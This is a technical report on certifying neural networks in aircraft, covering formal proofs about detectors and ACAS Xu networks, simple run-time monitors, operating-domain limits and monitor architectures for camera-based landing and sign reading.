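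The neuron in the first example outputs 0 for the training input (0.2, 0.4), so a simple monitor that stores the smallest and largest values seen would accept only 0. The robust monitor stores the range from 0 to 0.2. A new input of (0.28, 0.32) gives 0.14, which the simple monitor rejects and the robust one accepts. Cheng proves that if the robust monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within $\Delta$ of the new one.

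On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. It still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. The evaluation was preliminary, and some monitors that raised no false alarms raised hardly any alarms.

The improved rate is still about 1,500 times the limit worked out earlier for needless go-arounds. The proof explains little of the remaining excess, because it applies only to images that nearly duplicate a training image. A new photograph of a runway will usually differ from every stored one by more than a few grey levels in at least one pixel. As with the box detector, a wider range can add missed detections but never remove them, so the team has to check every gain from this proof against the requirement on missed detections.

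### Collision avoidance and written properties

Proof works much better when a network has few inputs and each is a named quantity. A long-standing test case is the set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict".

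Engineers can write requirements in terms of those five numbers. For example, if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". These limits on range, bearing and headings define a five-dimensional box, and a proof covers every encounter in it. The box contains actual flight situations, whereas a box of pixel changes covers variations of one photograph.

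Researchers wrote ten such properties. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each takes 186 queries. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The tools proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is an exact encounter in which the network violates the property. Developers can use it to fix the network, or hand that region over to a lookup table.

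A learned detector can also be checked over its whole input space if that space is small. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) does this for a detector with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. The tool finds an inner region where the detector is guaranteed to accept and a larger outer region beyond which it is guaranteed to flag. The border between them is undecided. The inner region has about 90% of the area of the true acceptance region, and the outer region has about 110%. Each region took a few seconds to compute on an ordinary processor.

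The F-15 novelty detector described earlier is closer to this case than to a camera detector. It works on seven named quantities, so engineers could state which combinations it must reject and try to prove that it rejects them.

### The tools in 2026

The verification competition is a good measure of progress because the organisers run every tool on the same problems. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

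Queries can now be posed about some very large networks, but settling them is harder. The largest network in the 2026 contest had 138 million parameters, and its 18 queries covered changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. On two classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries.

Another aviation problem, of intermediate difficulty, came from Collins Aerospace, which provided networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some queries test whether the prediction stays stable when readings change slightly, others whether it moves in the right direction as the readings change, and others whether it stays in an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 queries.

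The query language has also expanded and can now refer to two networks at once, or to one network applied to two inputs. The 2026 contest used the new version for 50 queries about the monotonicity of the collision-avoidance networks. A detector team would need a query about two networks to show that the rounded version on the flight computer always agrees with the trained one. Testing can easily miss the inputs where they differ.

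Classifiers built to allow proofs about familiar images are still less accurate than ordinary ones. One that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tools could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to about 0.008. When the allowed change was four times as large, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%. The ordinary classifier in Meinke and colleagues' work reached 95% accuracy on the same kind of photographs. A detector has an easier job than a ten-way classifier, but it too must be shown to accept normal images.

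An applicant would also have to trust the tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. One tool, SobolBox, infers from sampled inputs that a property holds, and it was penalized for two of its answers on a set of 21 queries. Its developer describes these inferred verdicts as unsound, so they would not count as proof under DO-333.

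DO-178C requires applicants to qualify a tool if it replaces a verification step and nobody checks its output. A tool that writes out its proof would make this requirement easier to meet, because a much smaller program could check the proof. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Rounding also matters because many tools reason about exact numbers, while an input very close to a threshold can change sides depending on how a computer does the arithmetic. A bound of 0.2 against a threshold of 0.5 leaves room for rounding error, but a bound of 0.49999 might not.

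### Fog and unfamiliar runways

The boxes in the detector experiments are much smaller than the changes weather makes to an image. In a simple model, fog of strength $a$ mixes each pixel value $v$ with pale grey, giving $(1-a)v + 0.8a$. In light haze, with $a = 0.1$, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.26. This change of 0.06 is six times the size of the 0.01 box, so a proof about the clear image does not apply to the hazy one.

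The team could instead try to prove that, for a given runway image, the detector flags the fogged version for every $a$ between, say, 0.4 and 0.9. Because only $a$ varies, this may be manageable even for a fairly large network. A proof would rule out the kind of gap that frosted blur exposed in the runway experiment, but only for effects that someone had written as a formula. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so the team would also need evidence that the formula resembles real fog.

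Similar formulas exist for camera movement, but they cover only small ranges. In one set of problems in the 2026 contest, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. An airliner on approach travels about 7 metres between images taken ten times a second.

A proof can also cover more than a box if a second network generates the images. In one problem from the contest, a generative network produces a camera image from four inputs, and a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by that image. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Because there are only four, a tool can prove something about a range of positions. *VeriFlow* (2024) similarly uses a learned model of the data to confine a proof to realistic inputs. In both cases the proof covers only what the learned model can represent, so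 it does not cover snow if the model has never produced snow. The learned model also needs assurance, because it is now part of the requirement.

A formula of this kind does not cover new types of runway. Suppose the team proves the fog property for 1,000 independent runway images with no failures. The proofs remove any doubt about fog strengths on those images, but the images are still a sample. The team can say only, with 95% confidence, that the property would fail on fewer than about 0.3% of images from the same source. That bound does not apply to types of runway missing from the source. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues more generally that verifying a model on all the images it might meet requires specifying that population.

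*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete requirement for a detector. Every input that the detector accepts should lie inside the operating domain that people have specified, and inside the set on which the guarded network is certain of its answer. A tool could check both conditions if somebody could describe these sets in terms of pixels. Cheng, Wu and colleagues consider a formal proof difficult and propose statistical tests instead. They also warn against defining the domain by things an image cannot reveal. A detector is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city, and a landing detector would have the same trouble with a list of approved airports, whereas a position sensor could easily check the location.

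If a property can be stated and proved, the two-channel argument from the previous section can be used again. A detector with a sound proof can be perfect with respect to that property, even if it misses many other things. The proof can show that the detector flags the listed causes, but not that those causes account for enough of the network's dangerous errors (all but one in 10,000 in the earlier example).

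## Simple monitors and what they cannot see

Proof covers a learned detector only where someone can write down a property worth proving. An engineer can instead build a monitor that checks only written properties of a few measured quantities, in code small enough to verify completely. Avionics companies already know how to develop such a monitor to level A, but whether it would catch the landing network's dangerous errors is much less certain.

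### What counts as simple

Aviation defines "simple" for hardware. DO-254, published in April 2000, separates simple devices from complex ones, and the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) still build on that edition. A device is simple only if "a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. The two agencies developed the text together and use practically the same words. Formally, the definition covers custom chips for functions at levels A, B and C. DO-178C has no such class for software, but nothing in the definition is specific to chips, so it can be used for any monitor.

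The definition is about verification, so a program's length does not determine whether it qualifies. Assessors look at how many functions and interfaces a device has, how simple they are, and how independent its blocks are. For digital designs they also count clocks, state machines and transitions between states. An applicant who classes a device as simple must justify this in the development plan. The classification mostly reduces documentation. The applicant must still define the device's functions, verify all of them, control its configuration and check that what is built conforms to the design.

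How much testing a monitor needs depends on whether its blocks are independent. Suppose the range monitor for the landing system reads its six quantities as 12-bit numbers, each with 4,096 possible values. Testing every combination would take $2^{72}$ tests, or about 150,000 years at a billion tests a second. But the monitor compares each quantity only with its own two limits. If an analysis shows that the six comparisons do not affect one another, engineers can cover all of the monitor's behaviour by testing every value of each quantity separately, which takes 24,576 tests, and then the 64 combinations of the six results. A monitor like this is the natural candidate for the possibly-perfect channel in Rushby and Littlewood's argument.

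A neural network does not meet the definition of simple, even though each neuron does only simple arithmetic, because the neurons in one layer feed those in the next and engineers cannot test them separately. The FAA warns that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex, and this also applies to a group of simple monitors. Ten monitors that each count up to three consecutive flags have $4^{10}$ joint states, about a million, and if they share a reset, engineers can no longer test them one at a time.

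Some learned monitors are simple. The eight fitted image limits described earlier could probably pass design assurance. A Mahalanobis detector is further from passing, because engineers have no list of right answers for testing whether it flags images unlike the training data.

### The argument for a simple monitor

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes an architecture called Simplex. Sorting a list illustrates the idea. Fast sorting programs are intricate, while a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items is easy to prove correct. For 1,000 items the slow method may need 499,500 comparisons, but checking that a list is in order takes only 999. So a computer can run an unproven fast program, check the result, and fall back on the slow method if the check fails. However,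 if a faulty program returned an ordered list of the wrong items, the check would accept it. The designer has to prevent that error separately, for example by allowing the fast program only to swap items.

For an aircraft, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety comes down to a written condition on quantities that the monitor can measure reliably.
2. Checking that condition is much easier than performing the function, so the monitor can be simple in the DO-254 sense.
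3. A verified backup can keep the aircraft safe from any state in which the condition still holds.
4. Nothing the complex function does can disable the monitor, the switch or the backup.

If all four hold, the complex function may do anything at all and the aircraft stays safe, so nobody has to trust it.

A drone near the edge of its permitted area satisfies them well. The backup is to brake. If $v$ is the highest speed the drone could reach before the backup takes over, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking deceleration, the monitor leaves the complex function in control only while the distance $d$ to the boundary satisfies

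$$d > v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration $a$ of 4 metres per second squared, the monitor must act at 60 metres. If a tailwind reduces $a$ to 2.5, it must act at 90 metres. The hard part of the engineering is finding the worst-case value of $a$, which depends on the drone's brakes and the wind. The monitor's design does not depend on how the software plans a route.

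ASTM International turned the pattern into a standard practice, F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft with complex functions, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems generally. Fenn and colleagues describe monitors that receive trusted inputs and look for invalid inputs, deviant outputs and errors in the function's execution. They find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation. However, they note that the monitor needs a specification that engineers can implement correctly, and they doubt that one is always available for a learned function. The assurance rules also allow a smaller reduction in rigor than the argument suggests, since they still require level C for the guarded function when a mistake could be catastrophic.

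### A collision-avoidance table with networks inside

The ACAS Xu networks, which the previous section used as an example of proof, are copies of lookup tables that engineers can check. The original system has five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each describes an encounter between two aircraft by six quantities: their distance, the bearing and heading of the intruder, the two speeds, and the time until they lose vertical separation. One table covers nearly 90 million combinations and stores the expected penalty for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system looks up the nearest combination and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

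The ACAS-Xu lookup tables take up about 4 gigabytes, and few memory devices of that size meet avionics constraints. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables in about 150 megabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the tables point by point.

| Network | Agreement where the table advises no turn | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
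|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks copy the table worst where the aircraft has to turn, although some of the disagreements are mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. An overall average would hide this problem. If 95 of every 100 states called for no turn, the first network would agree with the table about 96% of the time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed what happens when the networks actually steer an aircraft, which most earlier proofs about the networks had not covered. They found encounters that ended in collision even though their analysis assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight.

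In 2021, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed a hybrid that keeps the networks but uses them only where engineers have checked them in advance. The engineers divide the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. For each box $b$, they try to prove that every advisory the network could give anywhere in the box is one that the table gives there:

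$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(b).$$

A fast tool that can return only "proved" or "unknown" first checked all the boxes, taking about a quarter of an hour per network. Slower, exact tools then spent between 48 and 63 hours on the remaining boxes. The aircraft carries a list of every box that failed, along with the matching pieces of the table. Once a second in flight, ordinary code finds the current box and uses the table if the box is on the list and the network otherwise.

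The list can be very short. At 24 bytes per entry, the lists for two newly trained networks took about 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 170 of the 304,000 boxes. The older published network needed 974 kilobytes, or about 40,000 boxes. Part of the difference comes from training. The developers trained and tested the new networks on the whole table, which would normally be a mistake but made sense here because the aim was to memorise it.

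The run-time check in this design is simple because it only compares three numbers with a list. The engineers determined before the flight whether the network would be right, so the check does not have to judge this during the flight. As in the similar design that Fenn and colleagues examined, the network's own assurance level is not reduced, so the proof has to justify using the network outside the listed boxes.

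The proof allows some mismatches at the boundary between two advisories, where the table gives more than one answer within a box. There the network may give any of those answers, even one that is the table's answer only for a neighbouring point. In 87% of the boxes the table has a single answer, so a network that passes must match it exactly. The 304,000 boxes also cover only two aircraft at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, with no vertical separation left. The researchers consider those speeds the worst case most of the time. Covering every speed would take about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many, and at the 2021 rate the exact tools would need more than 600 years to check them. Today's tools are far faster and the work divides easily among computers, so the obstacle is probably the cost of computing.

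The stronger limitation is that the method needs a complete table to compare with, and a designer who has one may not need a network at all. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that share common branches. The diagrams keep the exact advisory for each encounter but drop the costs. Each encounter is encoded as 30 bits, and each question checks one bit. For one table, the first diagram had 902,180 nodes, and a better order of questions cut it to 483,638. A computer can verify that every encounter leads to exactly one advisory, and the diagrams run on small embedded computers. For collision avoidance, this seems better than a network with a safety net, at least at the highest assurance levels.

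### Written limits on operating conditions

Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) monitor a camera network that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site. The network has no underlying table, and they have flight-tested it on a drone. Their monitor checks whether the network is working in the conditions its developers built it for, called its operational design domain, which is much easier than checking whether it has missed someone. Several smaller monitors each supervise different parameters of that domain, and some of them look for out-of-distribution images using general properties of the picture.

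The DLR group writes many of its rules in RTLola, a language for conditions on streams of data. An engineer can define a stream for altitude or image brightness and state a condition on its current value or recent average, and a tool turns the text into a running monitor. The group has also derived RTLola specifications from a formal model of the operational design domain. A safety engineer can then review the rules in the form the aircraft will apply. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) reports experiments that include a drone landing on a ship, and flight tests in which specified monitors safeguarded learned components.

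A good rule has a reason behind it that does not come from the training data. Suppose the camera points straight down, is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. From a height $h$ it sees a strip of ground about $1.15h$ wide, so a person half a metre across covers

$$n = \frac{0.5 \times 1920}{1.15\,h} \approx \frac{830}{h}$$

pixels, with $h$ in metres. If tests show that the network needs at least 10 pixels, it may not be used above 83 metres. An engineer can defend this limit to a regulator with a sketch, and an altimeter can enforce it.

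The results of the DLR flights are encouraging but modest. Torens, Jünger and colleagues conclude that monitoring the operational design domain can support both the performance and the safety of the operation. A flight campaign of this kind can show that the rules run in real time and fire when they should, but not how often the network fails to detect a person while every rule is satisfied. For example, the network could miss someone in a grey coat on grey concrete, 40 metres below the drone on a cloudy day, without any rule being broken.

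*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the term "domain" is not well defined, and covers everything from the conditions engineers would ideally expect to those they can actually specify. Limits on the whole system also do not always match the limits of the training data. For example, "daylight, dry runway" permits a landing into a low winter sun, but the training images may all date from summer. The monitor would then enforce its rule correctly while the network operated in conditions absent from its training data.

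### No rule recognises a runway

The taxiway error in the camera landing example passes every simple check described so far, because a normal descent towards a taxiway on a clear afternoon breaks no written limit. Developers use a network here because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every condition, as Vidot and colleagues pointed out. For the same reason, nobody can write the monitor's rule. A simple monitor can check position, attitude and brightness, but it cannot check whether the marked strip is a runway, which is the task the network was built for. In the runway experiment, limits on position and attitude caught hardly more errors than random rejection.

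Moving the monitor to the network's output does not help much. Fenn and colleagues point out that such a monitor need not know how the network turns images into answers, but somebody must define which answers are safe, and the monitor has no view of the scene that produced them. They also see the problem as circular, because a design that must know the true situation to check perception already needs assured perception.

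*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) makes the objection more precise by separating perception from action. Perception builds a model of the surroundings, and action plans movements within it. Given an accurate model, conventional software can check whether a planned movement is safe, even if a learned planner produced it. The argument for simple monitors therefore works for action, but the monitor still has to get its own model of the surroundings, and that is the difficulty.

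Jha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitor. An independent monitor uses its own sensors and largely ignores the main system's plan. Examples are automatic emergency braking in a car and a check that the car is on a motorway in daylight. They endorse such monitors for last-second protection and for checking the operating conditions, and think conventional software can provide them. But a monitor without access to the plan may do harm. If a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping function acting as monitor could steer it back towards the cyclist.

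An integrated monitor evaluates the plan some time ahead, so it needs a model nearly as good as the main system's. Jha and colleagues see only unattractive ways to obtain it:

- If conventional software builds the model, it will be less accurate than the learned one and raise false alarms. If it were accurate enough, the main system could use it too.
- If a second learned system builds it, that system needs the assurance the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. It will also probably get less development and testing than the main one.

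This argument is strong for cars but weaker for landing, because the obstacles a car must avoid are not in any database, while runways are fixed and have been surveyed. A landing monitor that only had to reject guidance to the wrong place could work with a much poorer picture of the world than the main system. Whether that is enough depends on how close to the ground the aircraft relies on the guidance.

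### Checking the camera against a model of the world

Jha and colleagues propose to share the model and make its accuracy the focus of assurance. Ordinary perception works from the image to the world. Their approach instead uses the current model to predict what the sensors will report next, and the sensors return only the prediction error. If the error is small, the system makes a small correction and continues. A large error is a surprise, and the system has to decide whether a sensor is faulty, the model is wrong, or something in the world has changed. It may briefly ignore the sensor, rebuild the model, or move, for instance out of the sun.

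In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. A system designed on the assumption that objects persist from one moment to the next would have flagged these changes as suspicious.

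Checking prediction errors would catch some of the landing system's mistakes that a range check misses. Suppose the geometry software is set up for a runway 45 metres wide, and the network marks a taxiway 23 metres wide. Because the taxiway is about half the expected width, the software calculates a distance about twice the true one. From 2,000 metres away, the estimate is about 3,900. Ten seconds later the aircraft has flown 700 metres, but the estimated distance has shrunk by about 1,370. The inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's motion without any outside reference, would show about half the movement estimated from the camera. A simple monitor can detect this by subtracting one figure from the other and checking the difference against a limit.

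Other errors pass this check. If the taxiway is a former runway and still 45 metres wide, or if the network marks the wrong one of two parallel runways, the estimates still shrink at the right rate. Jha and colleagues describe this kind of fault in a perception system that is blind to red cars. It builds a model without red cars and predicts none, and its predictions are confirmed until the vehicle hits one. They also mention sensors that place everything ten feet to the left. A network that learned from bad labels to put the threshold at the start of the paving would make the same kind of consistent error.

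Their remedy is to remove such faults before service by running the perception system through a few million miles of simulated travel with rain and fog. This seems a reasonable way to look for faults that occur across a large region of inputs, and they keep it separate from the search for rare cases. But it is test evidence about a learned component, and it covers only the conditions the simulation contains. The paper is also purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, and Fenn and colleagues left its assessment for aviation to future work. At present, the approach is better treated as a source of extra checks than as an alternative to a level A monitor.

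A monitor can also check the runway corners found in the image against the camera's geometry. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for a consistency check. If inertial sensors supply the three attitude angles, five are left. The check usually catches a single misplaced corner, but it misses an error that moves all four corners to a parallel strip of the same size, because the correct runway would look exactly like that from another position.

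### An independent position

To catch the parallel strip, a monitor needs to know where the aircraft is without using the camera. Satellite navigation and a surveyed runway position can supply that, and the comparison is a simple subtraction. Let $c$ be the largest sideways error that the camera guidance may make in normal service, and $e$ a bound that the satellite error practically never exceeds. The monitor flags a difference larger than a threshold $T$. To avoid false alarms when both are working normally, $T$ has to be at least $c + e$. The monitor then accepts a wrong camera position whenever the satellite error happens to hide part of it, so the largest error that can get through is

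$$T + e = c + 2e.$$

A typical short-haul airliner has its main wheels about 4 metres either side of the centreline, which leaves roughly 18 metres to the edge of a 45-metre runway. With $c = 3$ and $e = 5$ metres, an error of up to 13 metres can go undetected, and the wheels stay on the runway. With $e = 10$, the undetected error can reach 23 metres, enough to put the wheels off the runway. Either monitor would easily reject a taxiway 200 metres away, but protection against shifted corners depends on $e$. This bound has to hold on almost every approach, so it is much larger than a satellite receiver's usual error. Height needs a similar check, which could use a radio altimeter.

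This answers much of the perception objection, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise a runway or have the quality of perception that Jha and colleagues expect a monitor to lack. They also think that different kinds of sensor may plausibly fail independently, while different interpretations of one sensor may not. However, if the operator wants the camera because satellite signals are jammed or unavailable, the monitor won't work in the situation the camera was meant for. The system must then either discontinue the approach or continue without the protection on which the network's assurance level depends.

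A more precise independent sensor does not avoid the trade-off. If the satellite position were accurate enough to catch every dangerous camera error down to the ground, it could also guide the landing, and the camera would mainly serve as a cross-check. Jha and colleagues ask why the main system could not use the conventional method, and their question applies here too. The second source is useful as a monitor when it is too coarse to land with but accurate enough to rule out the worst errors.

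### Narrowing the function

Designers can limit what the network can do instead of improving the monitor. In the landing system, ordinary code could start from the satellite position and let the camera correct it by no more than a fixed amount $L$. The sideways error then cannot exceed $L + e$, whatever the network outputs. With $L = 5$ and $e = 10$ metres, the limit is 15 metres, which keeps the wheels on the runway, whereas the comparison monitor with the same satellite receiver allowed 23. The limiter also causes no false alarms, because it reduces a large correction to $L$ instead of ending the approach. But if the satellite position is 10 metres off, a correct camera can remove only half of the error.

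A network that can mislead the aircraft by only a few metres may no longer be able to cause the catastrophic condition alone, so engineers can assign it a lower assurance level in the safety assessment. The limiter and the satellite position then need the high level. Both are conventional items, and engineers can verify the limiter in the way described for the range monitor.

Not every function has a limit that makes errors harmless. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision avoidance method for cars that enlarges each box the network draws around an object so that it is guaranteed to contain the object. If the drawn box and the true one overlap by a share $\tau$ of the area they cover together, the true edge can lie outside the drawn box by up to $1/\tau - 1$ times the drawn box's width, so enlarging the drawn box about its centre by a factor of $2/\tau - 1$ is enough. For an overlap of 70%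 the factor is about 1.9. The method works because a box that is too large only makes the car drive more cautiously. It does not help when the network misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge. It also does not suit runways, because an aircraft that treats the grass beside the runway as part of it is in more danger.

Restricting the operation can also help. If a runway network works only at surveyed airports with satellite navigation available, a hand-written monitor can check it for gross position errors. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, covers an even narrower function. It combines a run-time monitoring architecture with a camera network that guides an unmanned aircraft along the centre of a runway. An aircraft on the ground can brake to a stop if it is slow enough, and that backup is easier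 to assure than a go-around from a few metres up in fog.

Each restriction reduces the benefit of installing the camera. At an airport with good satellite guidance, the camera adds a few metres of accuracy and some protection against a wrong satellite position. It would add most at airports and in conditions with no second position source. There, the written checks cover attitude, descent, image quality and whether the picture is consistent with the aircraft's motion, but they would not stop a landing on a taxiway that used to be a runway.

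## Using a learned detector without resting the top level on it

A design can combine a simple level A monitor with a learned detector if the design's safety assessment still holds with the detector switched off.

### A detector behind a simple monitor

In the landing system, the simple monitor can be the comparison of camera and satellite positions from the previous section, which disconnects the guidance if the two differ too much. The learned detector takes the camera image by a separate path and sends a single flag to the disconnection logic. If $S$ is the simple monitor's flag, $L$ the detector's flag, $h$ the height above the runway and $h_0$ a fixed limit, the logic is

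$$\text{disconnect} = S \lor (L \land h > h_0).$$

If $L$ stays off when it should be on, the aircraft still has the simple monitor, which is all the assessment relied on. If $L$ comes on without reason, the crew goes around from above $h_0$, which is a minor event in this example. Below $h_0$ the logic ignores the detector, but the simple monitor keeps working down to the runway. If $h_0$ is 60 metres, the logic ignores the detector for roughly the last 16 seconds.

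| Part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runway network | C | The simple monitor is the strong member of the failure set |
| Position comparison and its satellite source | A | They guard against a catastrophic wrong position |
| Disconnection logic | A | An error here could block the simple monitor |
| Learned detector | D | The worst it can cause alone is a go-around |

The assurance level the detector needs depends on how the logic combines the two flags. A designer who wanted fewer needless go-arounds could require both flags before disconnecting. But if the detector failed to flag an abnormal image, the system would stay connected even when the simple monitor had flagged a difference in position, so the detector would need level A.

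Fenn and colleagues warn that extra monitoring of a learned function can make the monitor more complex and harder to verify. This is a good reason to keep the detector out of the level A item and connect the two through one flag. The two parts can also check for different problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* defines an out-of-distribution threat as an input that satisfies the operating conditions but differs from the training data. The simple monitor can enforce the operating conditions, and the detector can check for inputs such as images from a smeared lens on an otherwise normal approach. That framework sorts monitors by the threat they address, so an applicant would still have to assign each one an assurance level.

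The detector receives no assurance credit, so the simple monitor must cover the network's catastrophic errors by itself. If the satellite signal is missing, adding the detector does not restore that coverage.

A detector can also do harm by taking computing time from the network it guards. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) examines this problem for a camera-based emergency brake on a car, where a slower detector can be more accurate but leaves less time for the network. Yuhas and Easwaran chose the settings of both parts together, using a measure of risk that combines the severity and frequency of failures. This cut the risk by 42.3% compared with the baseline system, with the same hardware use. On an aircraft, the detector could have its own processor or a fixed share of computing time that it cannot exceed. If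 an uncredited detector's score arrives late, the logic can carry on without it, whereas a late score from a credited detector would have to count as a flag.

### Alerts for the crew

The detector's flag could instead light a caption in the cockpit and leave the autopilot connected, so that the crew decides whether to go around. With the detector out of the control path, a false alarm would no longer end an approach by itself, and level D may again be enough.

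An alert that matters to safety still has its own assurance level. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, considered three uses for a network that reads the signs beside taxiways and runways. If it only displays the signs to a pilot who is watching the surroundings anyway, they judge that a failure has minor effects and assign level D. If it warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, they assign level C. For fully autonomous taxiing, it would be level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft. The network's task is the same in all three cases, but the level depends on how people or systems use its output.

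The crew also needs time to respond to an alert. If they take five seconds to notice it, decide and act, an airliner on approach flies about 350 metres and descends about 18 metres in that time. An alert that first appears when the aircraft is a few metres above the runway in fog is therefore useless, and it may distract the crew at the worst moment.

Most alerts will be false, even with a good detector. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 100,000, and the detector flags 99% of those approaches and one normal approach in 1,000. The share of alerts that are genuine is

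$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-5}}{0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}} \approx 1\%.$$

A pilot who flies 500 approaches a year would get a false alert about every two years and a genuine one about every 200 years. The false alerts would be a small nuisance, but no pilot would learn from experience that an alert can be right. If the detector flagged 5% of normal approaches instead, the pilot would get 25 false alerts a year, and about one alert in 5,000 would be genuine. Crews would very probably learn to dismiss the alerts.

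Catching more errors hardly changes these shares, because they depend mostly on the false alarm rate. For half the alerts to be genuine, the detector could flag only about one normal approach in 100,000. A team would need about 300,000 normal approaches without a false alarm to support that rate. Training can help, since pilots already practise responses to warnings they may never get in service. But they would have to practise obeying an alert that is almost always wrong, and the runway would usually look normal to them when the alert came on.

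### Two networks and a comparator

A design can also leave out the detector. In the version of the sign reader that warns the crew, Dmitriev and colleagues send the camera image to two networks in parallel, and a small piece of conventional software compares their answers. If both networks report the same sign and their boxes around it overlap enough, the comparator passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

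The two networks were deliberately made different. YOLOv2 has a 19-layer core and finds and classifies signs in a single step. Faster R-CNN has a 50-layer core and first proposes places where a sign might be, then classifies them. Different people built the networks, one in MATLAB and the other in Python, and the networks were trained on images from two different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware, but the tests were run on the models, not on the flight computers.

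The comparator measures overlap as the runway experiment does, by dividing the shared area by the combined area. On test images from one of the simulators, the overlap averaged 0.66 and followed a beta distribution with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. Those parameters give a standard deviation of about 0.15, not the 0.54 printed in the paper, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. To keep the output available more than 95% of the time, Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32. On the fitted curve, about 2% of image pairs fall below that, so some disagreements about the type of sign can also occur before availability drops to 95%.

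This threshold is loose enough that two boxes of equal size can be offset by just over half their width and still pass. This hardly matters for a sign, provided both networks read it correctly. But on a runway 45 metres wide, a sideways offset of 23 metres would pass, which is enough to put an airliner's wheels on the grass. The overlap may also be low simply because the test images came from the simulator that supplied YOLOv2's training images, while Faster R-CNN was trained on images from the other one.

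The level C argument has two parts. The first is the allocation of level D to each network, which is enough because a wrong sign gets through only if both networks are wrong in the same way. This agrees with the major row of the table of functional failure sets. Dmitriev and colleagues do not state a level for the comparator, but under the monitor rule it would be C, which is easy to reach for code this small.

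The second part is a check against the software objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It covers 23 of them and leaves out those in areas that a network hardly affects, such as planning and source code.

| How the objective is met | Number |
|---|---|
| Directly | 14 |
| By testing the trained models instead of the final code | 4 |
| By appeal to the two-network architecture | 5 |

The five that rely on the architecture include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and measuring how much of the code's structure the tests cover. Trained parameters cannot meet these objectives, as an earlier section explained. Some of the 14 also depend on a generous reading. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the images as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level requirements, then review and test the network to show that it complies. A reviewer can confirm that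 the network exists and performs well, but cannot read it as a requirement.

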